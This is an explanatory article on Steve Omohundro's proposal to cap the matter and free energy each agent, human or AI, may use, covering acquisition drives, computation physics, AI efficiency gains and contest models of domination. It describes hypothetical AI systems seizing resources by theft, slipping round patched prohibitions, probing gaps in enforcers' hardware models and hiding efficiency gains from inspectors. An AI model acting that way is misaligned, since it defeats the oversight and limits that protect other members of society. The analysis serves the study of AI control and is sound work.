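# Capping the matter and free energy each agent may use in a multi-agent society

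## The proposal and the physical terms behind it

Capping the matter and free energy that each agent may use is a proposal to keep any one member of a society from dominating the rest. The society may contain people, AI systems, companies and human-machine hybrids, and each member may do what it likes within its limit. The idea goes back to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist with a doctorate in physics. In two talks, *Foresight Vision Talk* (2007) and *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), he argued that a society with very capable machines in it would have to limit how large or powerful any member could become. He only sketched the idea in these talks, so the version with explicit amounts of matter and energy has to be pieced together from his other work.

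### Why an agent would keep acquiring

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrated this with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to get more computing power, which it needs to search for moves, and more money, which would buy it chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against getting them by breaking into computers or robbing banks. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to prove theorems or cure a disease. Omohundro calls this a "drive", meaning an intermediate aim that many different final goals produce and that an agent will act on unless something explicitly opposes it.

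The drive to acquire resources has no obvious stopping point. Let V(r) be the best result an agent can expect, by the standard of its own goals, when it has resources r. V never falls as r grows, because the agent can leave any extra unused. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, made the same point about computer programs, that extra space never hurts, though each added unit generally helps less than the one before. V likewise flattens as r grows. An agent that follows its goals consistently will keep acquiring as long as the next unit brings more than the agent gives up to get it. What it gives up depends partly on how other agents can respond, so the drive is a problem for a whole society and not just for the designer of one machine.

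A modest goal doesn't guarantee modest use of resources. In a talk in March 2008, Omohundro described trying to write a goal with a clear end, for a system that may run only on particular hardware, studies chess for a year, plays the world champion once and then switches itself off. He had expected this to be trivially safe. Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on AI risk, pointed out that the system can never be certain that a year has passed or that the champion was not an impostor. If a mistake would be terrible by the system's own standard, even a tiny doubt justifies more checking. Omohundro concluded that such a system might try to use up everything in the universe on its investigations. This problem depends on the agent giving small probabilities their full weight; an agent that settled for being 99.9% sure would switch off on time.

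Agents also have a reason to acquire resources early, because they can then use them for longer and keep others from using them. In the same March 2008 talk, Omohundro traced this rivalry to physics. Space, time, matter and usable energy are all limited, and any portion of them can serve only one purpose at a time, so two agents compete even if they bear each other no ill will. These arguments concern idealised agents that pursue fixed goals consistently. Omohundro said that people fit this description only in part, and he expected self-improving machines to fit it much better.

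### Matter, free energy and the other terms

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions to reach goals. This definition is close to that of Omohundro (2009), who in *AGI-08 Talk* called a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever machinery it runs on. A person is an agent in this sense, and so is a company, which Omohundro elsewhere likened to an agent with the goal of maximising profit.

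*Matter* includes the silicon in a processor, the steel in a robot and the tissue in a body. It is measured in kilograms.

*Free energy* is energy that can still do useful work. (Neuroscientists have a "free energy principle", which is a different thing.) Physicists write it as

F = U − TS

where U is the total internal energy of a system, T is its absolute temperature and S is its entropy, roughly a measure of how spread out its energy and particles are. At a constant temperature, the most work anyone can get out of a change in the system equals the fall in F.

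A cylinder of compressed air at room temperature can drive a nail gun. If someone opens the valve and the air spreads through the room, it can no longer do that work. No energy disappears, and the air's energy U stays almost exactly the same, because the energy of a gas like air depends on its temperature and hardly at all on its volume. But its entropy rises, so its free energy F falls. A compressor can refill the cylinder only by using up at least as much free energy from somewhere else.

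An agent can reuse matter, but it uses up free energy and must keep replacing it. An agent that builds a computer out of ten kilograms of metal and silicon still has the ten kilograms when the computer is obsolete, and can make something else from them if it has the free energy to do so. A forest fire shows the same difference. Omohundro (2013), in *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, describes forests as stores of free energy that fires consume, though he uses the image to illustrate that dangerous systems are easier to stop early. After the fire, nearly all the atoms remain, as ash, water vapour and carbon dioxide, but the free energy is gone. A limit on matter therefore has to apply to how much an agent holds, and a limit on free energy to how fast the agent uses it.

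An agent's *budget* consists of the mass it may hold, in kilograms, and the free energy it may use per unit of time, in watts. An adult human body has a mass of about 70 kilograms and uses roughly 100 watts from food. The machines that serve a resident of a rich country use several kilowatts more, and it is hard to decide whether that power counts against the resident's budget or someone else's.

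The period over which the allowance is measured affects how much power an agent can deliver at once. An allowance of 24 kilowatt-hours a day averages one kilowatt, but an agent that could spend it all in one second would deliver about 86 megawatts. If the purpose of the limit is to prevent sudden attacks, the rule has to hold over short periods as well as long ones. It also has to limit use as well as intake, since otherwise an agent could take in energy slowly, store it as fuel and release it all at once.

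A *cap* is the upper limit that a rule places on an agent's budget. A *floor* is a minimum budget that the society guarantees to every agent. It would be natural to treat the floor as a separate question about welfare, but it also affects domination. Suppose one agent sits at a cap of c and the other n − 1 agents sit at a floor of f. The first agent's share of everything in use is

c / (c + (n − 1)f)

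With 100 agents, a cap of 10 units and a floor of 1, the largest share one agent can have is 10/109, or about 9%. Without a floor, an agent can have 100% of the total while obeying the cap, if the other 99 have nothing. A cap alone limits the amount each agent has, but limiting its share also requires a floor.

*Capability* is what an agent can compute or do with its budget, while *power* is its ability to decide outcomes that other agents contest. A machine that finds brilliant chess moves in an empty room has a lot of capability but no power over anyone. A cap limits the budget directly and affects capability and power only to the extent that they depend on it. Omohundro referred to the "size" of entities in 2007 and their "power" in 2009 without defining either word. In 2013, he wrote that anyone who hopes to stop harmful systems must understand how power scales with the matter and free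 energy a system controls.

### What Omohundro proposed, and when

The parts of the proposal appeared separately. At Stanford on 24 October 2007, Omohundro described machines' drive to acquire resources and listed free energy and matter among those resources, along with money, space and time. As a remedy, he proposed building human values, including respect for property rights, into the machines from the beginning, but he did not propose limiting anyone's resources.

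Eleven days later, Omohundro spoke at a weekend meeting held by the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology. He asked the audience to help design the year 2030, assuming that self-improving AI and molecular manufacturing both existed. He compared the task to that of the American founders, who split government into branches so that no individual could gain too much power. The last item in his long list of open questions was size. To keep a single entity from taking over everything, he said, "we have to limit the upper size of entities". He then asked, "Where do we put that limit and how do we do that?" and whether such a limit would be a good thing today. This is the earliest statement of the proposal in his talks, and it gives no unit or number. Nearby in the list, he worried about unlimited copying and leaned towards leaving thought free and limiting only actions.

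Omohundro's AGI-08 talk of March 2008 gave a clearer list of what could be limited, naming the basic resources as "space, time, free energy and matter". He argued that having more of them helps with almost every goal and concluded that designers must be very careful, but again he did not mention a cap.

The limit appeared again in a talk Omohundro gave to the Bay Area Artificial Intelligence Group on 22 February 2009. His slides assumed a "complex ecosystem of humans, AIs, and hybrids", some built to cooperate and some not. He wanted social contracts that the participants would enforce themselves and that would stay stable despite malice, accident, collusion and deception. On a slide about monitoring he wrote "Must limit the maximum power of individuals", between a line on enforcement by groups of entities and a line on preventing collusion. The limit is therefore part of his account of enforcement,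 since groups can keep individuals in check only if no individual is stronger than the group. The idea of freedom within the limit comes from another slide, which called for "provably least restrictive constraints". This suggests working out the loosest rules that still secure the properties a society wants. Omohundro treated whether physical resources settle conflicts as an open question, and put it to his audience in terms of offence and defence.

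In *Complexity Virtualization and the Future of Cooperation* (Self-Aware Systems, 2010), the slides for a talk he gave that August, Omohundro noted that cooperation by contract "Requires a powerful enforcement agency". It seems the 2009 limit would forbid an agency strong enough to hold everyone to the contract, unless the agency is a coalition of members who each stay under the cap.

From 2011 on, Omohundro wrote more concretely about resource limits, but for individual AI systems rather than a society of agents. The abstract for a 2011 talk, on the website of Self-Aware Systems, where he was president, includes "using only specified resources" among the safety properties of early, deliberately limited AI systems. In "The Future of Computing", a short article posted on the same site in January 2012, he imagined a system whose values let it run only on one piece of hardware, for a set time,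 on "a fixed budget of energy and other resources". That phrase is the closest he comes to a cap in physical units.

Of Omohundro's two longer works from this period, the book chapter "Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good", which he announced in March 2012, contains no cap on the matter and free energy of each agent. It calls for precise laws that intelligent systems would enforce on uncooperative ones, but does not name a resource limit among them. The other is a preprint, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013). The posts he excerpted from it, on harmful systems, universal drives, mathematical proof and safe development, contain no per-agent cap either. One post does describe a danger in the same physical terms as the cap: a "greedy" system whose goals reward it for controlling as much matter and free energy in the universe as possible. Another, *The Safe-AI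 Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), explains that engineers would use tightly limited early systems to design freer successors, much as builders of stone arches used a wooden form until the arch could stand. Omohundro's October 2014 slides for *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* again list "Specified resources" as something that mathematics can guarantee, but again set no cap for each member of a society.

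The physical cap is thus a reconstruction. It takes the limit on each member's size or power from Omohundro's 2007 and 2009 works and expresses it in the resources he thought basic. This step is natural given how he defined greed, but he does not take it in these works. A temporary limit on a prototype, which its designers intend to relax, also differs from a standing limit on every member of a society, including humans and companies. Reasons for the temporary limit don't automatically apply to the standing one.

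### How a cap differs from other rules

Most law works by forbidding particular acts. Omohundro's 2012 article shows how this can fail with a determined agent. The chess robot discovers that it could rob people who withdraw money from cash machines. Its designers give it a revulsion to being within ten feet of a cash machine, so it robs people from just outside that distance. They teach it that stealing money is wrong, so it steals something else. They forbid it to take things by force, so it hires people to do it. None of these patches removes its reason for acquiring money. A cap on use doesn't require anyone to foresee the robot's methods, because it limits how much the robot may use, however the robot got it. But a cap doesn't restrict what an agent does within its budget, so a society with caps would still need a law against murder, which takes very little energy.

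In the same article, Omohundro suggested countering the acquisition drive by giving a system goals that place a low value on resources outside "a fixed initially-specified pool". If that works, the system has no motive to exceed its budget and nobody needs to stop it. But the limit then depends on the system's understanding of the world, which may differ from its designers', and a system that aims to comply may still fail to find actions that do. An external constraint doesn't depend on the agent's understanding and can apply to any agent, whatever its goals. However, Omohundro noted that an agent motivated to break such a constraint will search for places where the enforcers' model of the hardware doesn't match the hardware. He recommended using both internal and external limits for early AI systems. A society that includes people and companies can't rewrite the goals of its existing members,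 so their cap has to be external.

A cap on a society's total use is another kind of rule, even though it might have the same units. Suppose ten agents share a total limit of 100 units. They obey it even if nine use one unit each and the tenth uses 91. If each agent instead has a cap of 20 and there is no total limit, no agent can get near 91, but the ten together may use 200, and that figure rises with every new agent. A total limit protects a shared supply or an environment, but only limits on each agent affect who can dominate whom. A crowded society might well need both.

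### What has to hold for a cap to work

A society could set one cap on matter, in kilograms, and another on the rate of free energy use, in watts, and apply both to every member. These caps would keep any member from dominating only if several conditions held at once, and meeting one condition well wouldn't make up for failing another. For example, perfect measurement would be of little use if an agent could split itself into a thousand copies, each with a full budget.

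1. The budget has to put a real bound on capability. An agent that can't acquire more still has every reason to get more out of each joule and each atom, so the bound has to survive improvements in efficiency.
2. A bound on capability has to carry over into a bound on power. That depends on how conflicts between unequal agents turn out, and on whether the smaller ones can combine.
3. The rule has to attach to the right unit. Someone must decide when copies, subsidiaries and hired helpers count as one agent with one budget.
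4. The figures have to be low enough to prevent domination and high enough for members to live and do worthwhile things, and the society needs a way of dividing what there is that its members will accept.
5. Someone has to measure what each agent holds and uses, and be able to stop an agent that goes over, without becoming the dominant power in the process.
6. Ways of influencing others that need hardly any matter or energy, such as persuasion, must not be enough to dominate by themselves. An agent that can steer how a million others spend their budgets has little need of a larger one.

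## How much thinking and acting a fixed budget buys

A budget limits an agent's capability only if what the agent can do with each joule and each kilogram is also limited. Some physical tasks are already close to that limit. A good electric motor turns more than 90% of its input energy into motion, so no invention will let an agent lift much more with a kilowatt than a well-built crane lifts today. Computation is still far from any known limit, even though engineers have been reducing the energy it needs for decades. A cap in watts therefore restricts lifting much more firmly than it restricts thinking.

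### Physical work

Lifting a mass m through a height h takes at least mgh joules, where g is the strength of gravity. An agent with one kilowatt can therefore raise 100 kilograms at about one metre per second at most, however clever it is. Moving the same load along level ground has no such minimum, because the energy goes into overcoming friction, which better engineering can reduce.

It is harder to say how much manufacturing a fixed budget buys. In his 2007 talk to the Foresight Institute, Omohundro described a tabletop factory that the engineer Eric Drexler had designed on paper in his book *Nanosystems*. It would weigh about a kilogram, use about 1.3 kilowatts and make about a kilogram of products an hour, including copies of itself. Without a cap, the number of factories could double every hour, and after ten hours 1,024 of them would be using 1.3 megawatts. An owner capped at 13 kilowatts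 could run only ten at a time, so output would level off at ten kilograms an hour. If the owner were also limited to 100 kilograms of matter, production would have to stop after about half a day unless the factories started recycling what they had made. The design runs on acetone and air, so a cap on electricity alone would not cover its fuel.

### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Computation also requires a minimum amount of energy, but only for erasing bits. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell to a standard value, such as 1, whatever it held before. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961, and *Quantum Thermodynamics* (2019) goes through his reasoning. Someone who knows the cell's value can set it to 1 by flipping a 0 or leaving a 1 alone. Either procedure can run backwards, so neither has to waste any energy. But a single procedure that works in both cases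 takes two possible starting states to the same final state. It can't run backwards, because nobody can recover the old value from the new one.

The entropy of the cell has now fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much. At an absolute temperature T, that means releasing heat of at least

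E = kT ln 2

Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, that minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one kilowatt allows at most 3.5 × 10²³ erasures a second. According to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012.

Real machines use more energy than Landauer's minimum, partly because a device can reach it only by working infinitely slowly. *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) derives a higher minimum for erasures that finish in a finite time. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) finds that the minimum energy also grows without limit as the required accuracy rises.

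An agent can save energy by spreading its computation over more matter and running it more slowly. For slow processes, the extra energy an erasure uses above the theoretical minimum is roughly inversely proportional to the time it takes. An agent can therefore replace one processor with two, run each at half speed, and get the same output for about half the extra energy. A tight cap on energy and a loose cap on matter would encourage agents to do this.

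### Colder surroundings and reversible computing

Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase more bits in a colder place. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, reviewed the physical limits on planet-sized computers, or "Jupiter brains". He says that erasing a bit takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²³ joules at 3 kelvin, the temperature of the background radiation in space. That is a hundredth of the minimum at room temperature.

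An agent on Earth can't get this saving by using a refrigerator. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to 300 kelvin, which brings the total energy needed back to exactly the room-temperature amount. In deep space an agent doesn't need a refrigerator, but cold objects radiate heat very slowly. Radiating a kilowatt takes about two square metres of black surface at 300 kelvin and about 1.8 square kilometres at 10 kelvin. A cap on matter would limit the size of the radiator an agent could build. Still, two agents with the same cap in watts could differ a lot in capability just because one is somewhere colder.

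Reversible computing goes further by avoiding erasure. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) recounts that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to convert any program for an idealised computer into one whose every step can run backwards. Roughly, the machine keeps a record of what it does, copies out the answer, and then retraces its steps until the record is blank again. Sandberg reports that the converted program takes time proportional to the original's and somewhat more memory. So in principle there is no limit to the computation an agent can get from a joule.

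Some erasure is hard to avoid in practice. Correcting an error is irreversible because it takes several wrong states to the same right one. A computer also can't always undo its observations of the outside world, because the world changes unpredictably. Reversible logic would not save much energy in conventional chips anyway, since they lose 30–60% of their energy in wires and signal repeaters, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*. Sandberg expects large computers to need relatively modest amounts of energy for corrections, repairs and dealing with the environment.

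An agent that ignored the outside world could thus think using very little energy, but it would have no power over anyone. To dominate others, it would have to watch them and respond, and unless its memory kept growing, new observations would eventually have to replace old ones. Replacing them uses energy, so an energy cap would limit even an agent with ideal hardware, though nobody knows by how much.

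### Limits on very large computers

A cap on matter limits memory. Sandberg cites an estimate by Drexler of about ten atoms per bit, or 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre at the density of diamond. One kilogram would then hold about 10²⁴ bits. Matter like that in white dwarf stars might hold up to 10²⁹ bits per cubic centimetre, but it is up to a million times as dense as water, so a kilogram of it would hold only about 70 times as much as a kilogram at the density of diamond. This is a good reason to cap mass rather than volume, since an agent might store far more in the same volume by compressing its matter.

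Heat restricts large computers well before they run out of places to put bits. Suppose a solid ball of radius r produces P watts of heat in each cubic metre and can lose it only by radiating from its surface. The heat grows with r³ and the surface with r², so there is a largest radius at which the ball stays below a temperature T:

r = 3σT⁴ / P

Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in SI units, which links temperature to radiated power. If the material survives up to 1,000 kelvin, a ball that produces one watt per cubic metre can have a radius of up to 170 kilometres. If it fails at 600 kelvin, the limit is 22 kilometres. Sandberg points out that separate radiators or a more spread-out design would do better than a ball, but signals take longer to cross a spread-out machine.

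Gravity also sets a limit. By Sandberg's rough estimate, a ball of diamond would crush its own chemical bonds at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, when its mass would be more than twice the Earth's. None of these limits is low enough to prevent domination, so a society that wants members of comparable size has to set its own.

### What one kilowatt runs

Omohundro used another of Drexler's designs, a mechanical computer that calculates with tiny sliding rods, to show how much computation a modest budget might allow. Each processor is a cube 400 nanometres wide that does 10⁹ operations a second on 60 nanowatts, so each operation uses 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. That is about 20,000 times Landauer's minimum for one bit at room temperature.

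One kilowatt would run about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ of these processors and give 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Packed tightly, they would fill about one cubic millimetre and weigh about four milligrams, even if they were solid diamond. Almost any cap on matter would allow that, so of the two caps, only the one on energy limits the computation here. Cooling is a serious problem, though, because by Sandberg's formula a solid ball of these processors cooled only by radiation could be no larger than about one processor. Omohundro suggested spacing them out until the whole computer was the size of a sugar cube.

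Present hardware does far less computation with the same power. Nvidia rates its B200, an AI chip it announced in 2024, at up to 1,000 watts and about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Drexler's processors would do more than 7,000 times as many operations with the same kilowatt. The comparison is rough because the two machines do different kinds of operations.

A human brain uses about 20 watts, so a kilowatt would run 50 brains, or ten people if it also has to keep their bodies alive. Whether 50 brains out-compute one B200 depends on how many operations per second it takes to match a brain, and estimates differ enormously. At 10¹⁵, the brains together do about 20 times as much computing as the chip, but at 10¹³ the chip does about four times as much as the brains.

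An agent that uses P watts and gets e operations from each joule does eP operations a second. The cap limits P but not e, so it bounds capability only at a given efficiency. Agents that would otherwise try to acquire more resources will try to raise e instead.

### How quickly AI gets more from the same compute

Better hardware performs more operations per joule, and better software achieves more with each operation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress by how much less compute (number of operations) a developer needs to reach the same capability.

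Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate of this progress. They took 1,324 scores by 179 AI models on 38 standard tests and fitted a capability number to every model and a difficulty number to every test. That let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then related a model's capability C to the compute F that went into training it:

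C = k log F + b

In this formula, k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

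At that rate, the effective compute from a fixed budget doubles about every 4.6 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 6). After one doubling, an agent does as well as it would have with twice the compute and the old methods, though this doesn't make it twice as capable. Each doubling adds about 0.12 to C, so C would still rise by about 0.3 a year with training compute held constant. Leading models, whose compute was growing, gained about 0.55 a year. By this estimate, a freeze on compute would have slowed progress by a little under half.

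The figure of six is very uncertain. Estimates across the three Llama families range from no improvement at all to 50-fold a year. These estimates cover only training, whereas an agent also spends part of its budget running the finished model. They also leave out improvements in chips. If the energy per operation halved every two years as well, an agent under a fixed cap in watts could do about 8.5 times as much each year as the year before.

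Figures from the AI company Anthropic also suggest that compute is a poor guide to capability. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) presents internal data on the training of Anthropic's Claude models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress.

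One B200 running at its full rated speed, which real training runs don't reach, would need about 1,400 years to do 10²⁶ operations. An agent capped at one kilowatt therefore won't train such a model today. But if the computing required keeps falling sixfold a year, four years from now the same agent could match that model with about 13 months of computing on the same chip. It could also copy a model that somebody else had trained.

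Four years is probably too soon for so small an agent, because many improvements help large projects more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some even do harm at small scales. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, moving from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers, the kind behind today's language models, was equivalent to using about six times the compute for training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times for runs of 10¹⁷. A low cap would therefore keep agents from fully benefiting from some new methods, so the cap would stay effective for longer than the sixfold figure suggests.

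### Lowering the cap

A society could lower the cap as fast as efficiency rises. To offset sixfold yearly gains, a cap of 1,000 watts would have to fall to 167 watts after one year, 28 after two and 5 after three. A human body needs about 100 watts, so a single cap for everyone would become lethal to humans during the second year. It would also take away an agent's ability to travel or keep warm, since the efficiency of those activities isn't rising sixfold every year. The society could instead lower only the part of the budget used for computing. That seems much more sensible, but someone would have to distinguish computing from other uses.

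Whoever lowers the cap also has to know how efficient agents have become, and a convenient measure can mislead. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A regulator who watched only the loss would have missed this improvement. Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including tests of finished models.

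In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their test usually took two or three months to detect that progress had doubled in speed, and it raised a false alarm in 38% of the runs where nothing had changed. At the sixfold yearly rate, three months of progress has the same effect as about 57% more compute.

A cap might slow the efficiency gains themselves, since researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

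(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Cutting research compute to a tenth would then slow progress by a factor of 2.8. If AI systems on the same hardware also did the labour, both inputs would shrink and progress would slow tenfold. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies move compute away from capabilities research. They roughly estimate that doing so from January 2027, with a 15% cap, would delay runaway AI progress by a year.

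These estimates don't carry over directly to a cap on each agent, because a thousand capped agents could divide the research and pool what they learned. The cap would hold them back only where a single experiment needed more compute than they could combine. It mainly slows the discoveries that one agent makes alone and keeps secret, which are also the most dangerous ones for this proposal.

### Waiting for physical limits

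Efficiency may eventually stop rising, and a fixed cap would then mean a fixed capability, but chips still have much room to improve. One operation on a B200 uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly 150 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, chips could still improve by a factor of 150,000. *Correlations and Work Statistics in Critical Quantum Systems* (2022) mentions a prediction that computers will reach Landauer's limit around 2050, based on Koomey's law, the historical rise in computation per joule.

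Reversible computers could go below that limit. Landauer's bound sets the minimum energy needed for each erasure, so it doesn't limit the savings from better algorithms that need fewer erasures. Planning a campaign or designing a machine must take some minimum amount of computation, but nobody knows how much. Physical limits may make caps stable in the very long run, but an agent that reached those limits decades before the others could have thousands of times their capability on the same budget.

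### Sharing the gains

If efficiency can't be kept from rising, a society could try to make it rise for everyone at once. When all agents get the same e operations from each joule and use equally good methods, the ratio between two agents' computing depends only on their budgets, however high e goes. Sharing efficiency gains serves the cap's purpose better than trying to freeze capability, because domination depends on agents' relative capability. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends something similar for AI companies in its "Plan A", which would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

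The cap's obvious weakness is that agents can keep more efficient methods secret. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an agent whose private methods are six months ahead of the published ones has the equivalent of about 2.4 times its budget. Inspectors who measured only its energy use would not detect this advantage.

Even complete openness about algorithms can widen gaps between agents. Suppose one agent's budget allows a training run of 10¹⁷ operations and another's allows 10¹⁵, a ratio of 100 to 1. Both then switch from LSTMs to Transformers. On Forethought's figures, the switch multiplies the larger agent's effective compute by 28 and the smaller one's by 6, so the ratio becomes about 470 to 1. Sharing works best when budgets are close together, which is another reason to have a floor as well as a cap. People can't install a better algorithm in their own brains, so they would benefit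 only through machines they run within their budgets.

Sharing also makes it easier for everyone to reach capabilities that are dangerous in absolute terms, such as designing a weapon. After Anthropic released its figures, backslashN (2026) raised this worry in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Plan A treats publication as safe because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use the published methods, but backslashN feared that unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough, or might be already. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that matching Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026, would still take about 10²⁶ operations with the newest methods. That is the same 1,400 years of training for an agent with one kilowatt and one B200, but 1,400 such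 agents together could do it in one year.

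## When a limit on resources limits power over others

If two agents use equally good methods, the one with the larger budget can compute and do more. How much power this gives it over the other depends on how much resources affect the outcome of conflicts between them. In some kinds of conflict a small advantage in resources is almost always decisive, while in others even a large one hardly matters. The same cap could therefore prevent domination in one society but not in another.

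### From budgets to chances of winning

Economists describe conflicts with a *contest function*, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from the resources each commits. The most common one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock:

p_i = r_i^m / Σ_j r_j^m

Here r_i is the amount agent i commits, p_i is its chance of winning, and the sum runs over everyone in the contest. If the contestants can divide the prize, p_i can be agent i's share instead. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied such formulas to wars, lawsuits, strikes, election campaigns and quarrels between siblings. He called the exponent m the "mass effect parameter". An agent with twice its rival's resources wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1, 80% if m is 2 and 94% if m is 4. As m grows without limit, the larger side's chance of winning approaches 100%.

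Nobody knows what m would be in a conflict between very capable machines. *Contest functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, surveys four ways of deriving such functions and finds that all four can produce Tullock's formula. That is some reason to trust the formula's general shape, but the value of m still has to come from evidence about the particular kind of conflict.

With only two agents, the odds in favour of the first are (r₁/r₂)^m. Under a cap c and a floor f, the most unequal pair possible has one agent at c and the other at f, so the best odds any agent can have against another are

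(c/f)^m

If the odds of winning a conflict equal the ratio of the two agents' resources raised to the power m, then with a cap of 10 units and a floor of 1, the odds favour an agent at the cap over one at the floor by 10 to 1 if m is 1, 100 to 1 if m is 2, and 10,000 to 1 if m is 4. As the floor falls towards zero, these odds grow without limit, however low the cap is. A cap without a floor therefore doesn't guarantee protection for any particular agent, because that agent may be too poor to resist another that obeys the cap.

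A society could also set the cap based on the odds it will tolerate. If it wants no agent to have more than a 75% chance of winning against any other (odds of 3 to 1), the cap can be three times the floor when m is 1, but only 1.7 times when m is 2 and 1.3 times when m is 4, which requires nearly equal budgets.

These figures assume that a unit of resources is equally effective for every agent. Hirshleifer points out that multiplying each side's resources by an effectiveness coefficient removes this assumption. If computing alone decides the conflict, an agent whose private software is six months ahead has a coefficient of about 2.4. With m at 2, its odds against a rival with the same budget are about 6 to 1, twice what the society in the example would tolerate.

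### One large agent against many small ones

Suppose one agent holds 10 units, 99 others hold one unit each, and the exponent m is 2. If all of them compete separately, the large agent's chance of winning is 100/(100 + 99), or about 50%. If the 99 act as one, with every agent's budget unchanged, their 99 units count as 99², and the large agent's chance falls to 100/(100 + 9,801), or about 1%.

The value of combining depends heavily on m:

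| m | Large agent's chance against 99 separate rivals | Its chance against the 99 acting as one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 24% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 99% | 0.01% |

When m is 1, combining makes no difference, and the large agent's chance of winning is its share of all the resources. When m is below 1, small agents do better apart. Above 1, a higher m makes the large agent more likely to beat isolated rivals but less likely to beat united ones. An alliance is therefore the best protection in the conflicts where a modest advantage is most threatening.

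If m is 2 and the rest stay neutral, 30 of the small agents can beat the large one 90% of the time. But they have to notice the threat, agree to act and trust each other to turn up, and the formula doesn't account for the effort this takes. The large agent may also find allies, so the result depends on which groups the rule treats as one agent.

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester reached a similar conclusion about battles during the First World War. Suppose two forces of sizes A and B fire at each other, and each unit destroys enemy units at a constant rate, a for the first force and b for the second. Then

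dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. The first force wins if aA² is larger than bB², so a force's strength is its effectiveness per unit times the square of its size, a result known as Lanchester's square law.

If all units are equally effective, 99 fighting together destroy a force of 10 and lose only about half a unit, since √(99² − 10²) is about 98.5. If the 99 fight one at a time, each fight reduces the square of the opposing force's size by 1. That square starts at 100, so the force of 10 defeats all 99 and has one unit left.

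The numbers match those in the example with m = 2, but the square law isn't a contest function with that exponent. Lanchester's equations are deterministic, so the stronger force always wins. Hirshleifer treats them as the limit of Tullock's formula as m goes to infinity. The square law also requires that every unit can fire at any enemy. For hand-to-hand fighting, where units meet one against one, Lanchester proposed a linear law. Under that law, strength is proportional to size, and concentrating a force gives no extra advantage.

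Under the square law, a force of 10 units can match 99 united units only if each of its units is about 98 times as effective. If effectiveness rose sixfold a year along with software, which is probably an overestimate, the large agent would need a secret lead of about two and a half years. A six-month lead is enough to threaten one agent of equal size, but not a determined majority.

### Whether more matter and free energy always wins

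On a slide headed "Offense vs. defense" in his February 2009 talk, Omohundro asked "Does more matter and free energy win?", whether two entities of different power can coexist, and whether cooperation has to be built in. A cap has to make everyone nearly equal if the largest agent always wins, but it can be much looser if weaker agents can defend themselves with little matter and free energy.

In his abstract for the talk, Omohundro argues that posing a problem often takes far fewer resources than solving it, and that this asymmetry "appears to allow some range of weaker entities to coexist with stronger entities". A machine with no rivals would make itself compact and efficient. A machine in conflict would therefore also try to make its physical structure so complicated that its opponents have to waste resources on sensing and representing it.

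Encryption shows how much easier defense can be than attack. An agent can encrypt a file with a 128-bit key using very little energy, but an attacker without the key may have to try all 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possibilities. Even if each try used only Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit, an attacker with one kilowatt at room temperature would need about 31 million years to try them all. The defender can more than offset a tenfold increase in the attacker's energy budget by adding four bits to the key, so the ratio of their budgets hardly matters in this kind of contest.

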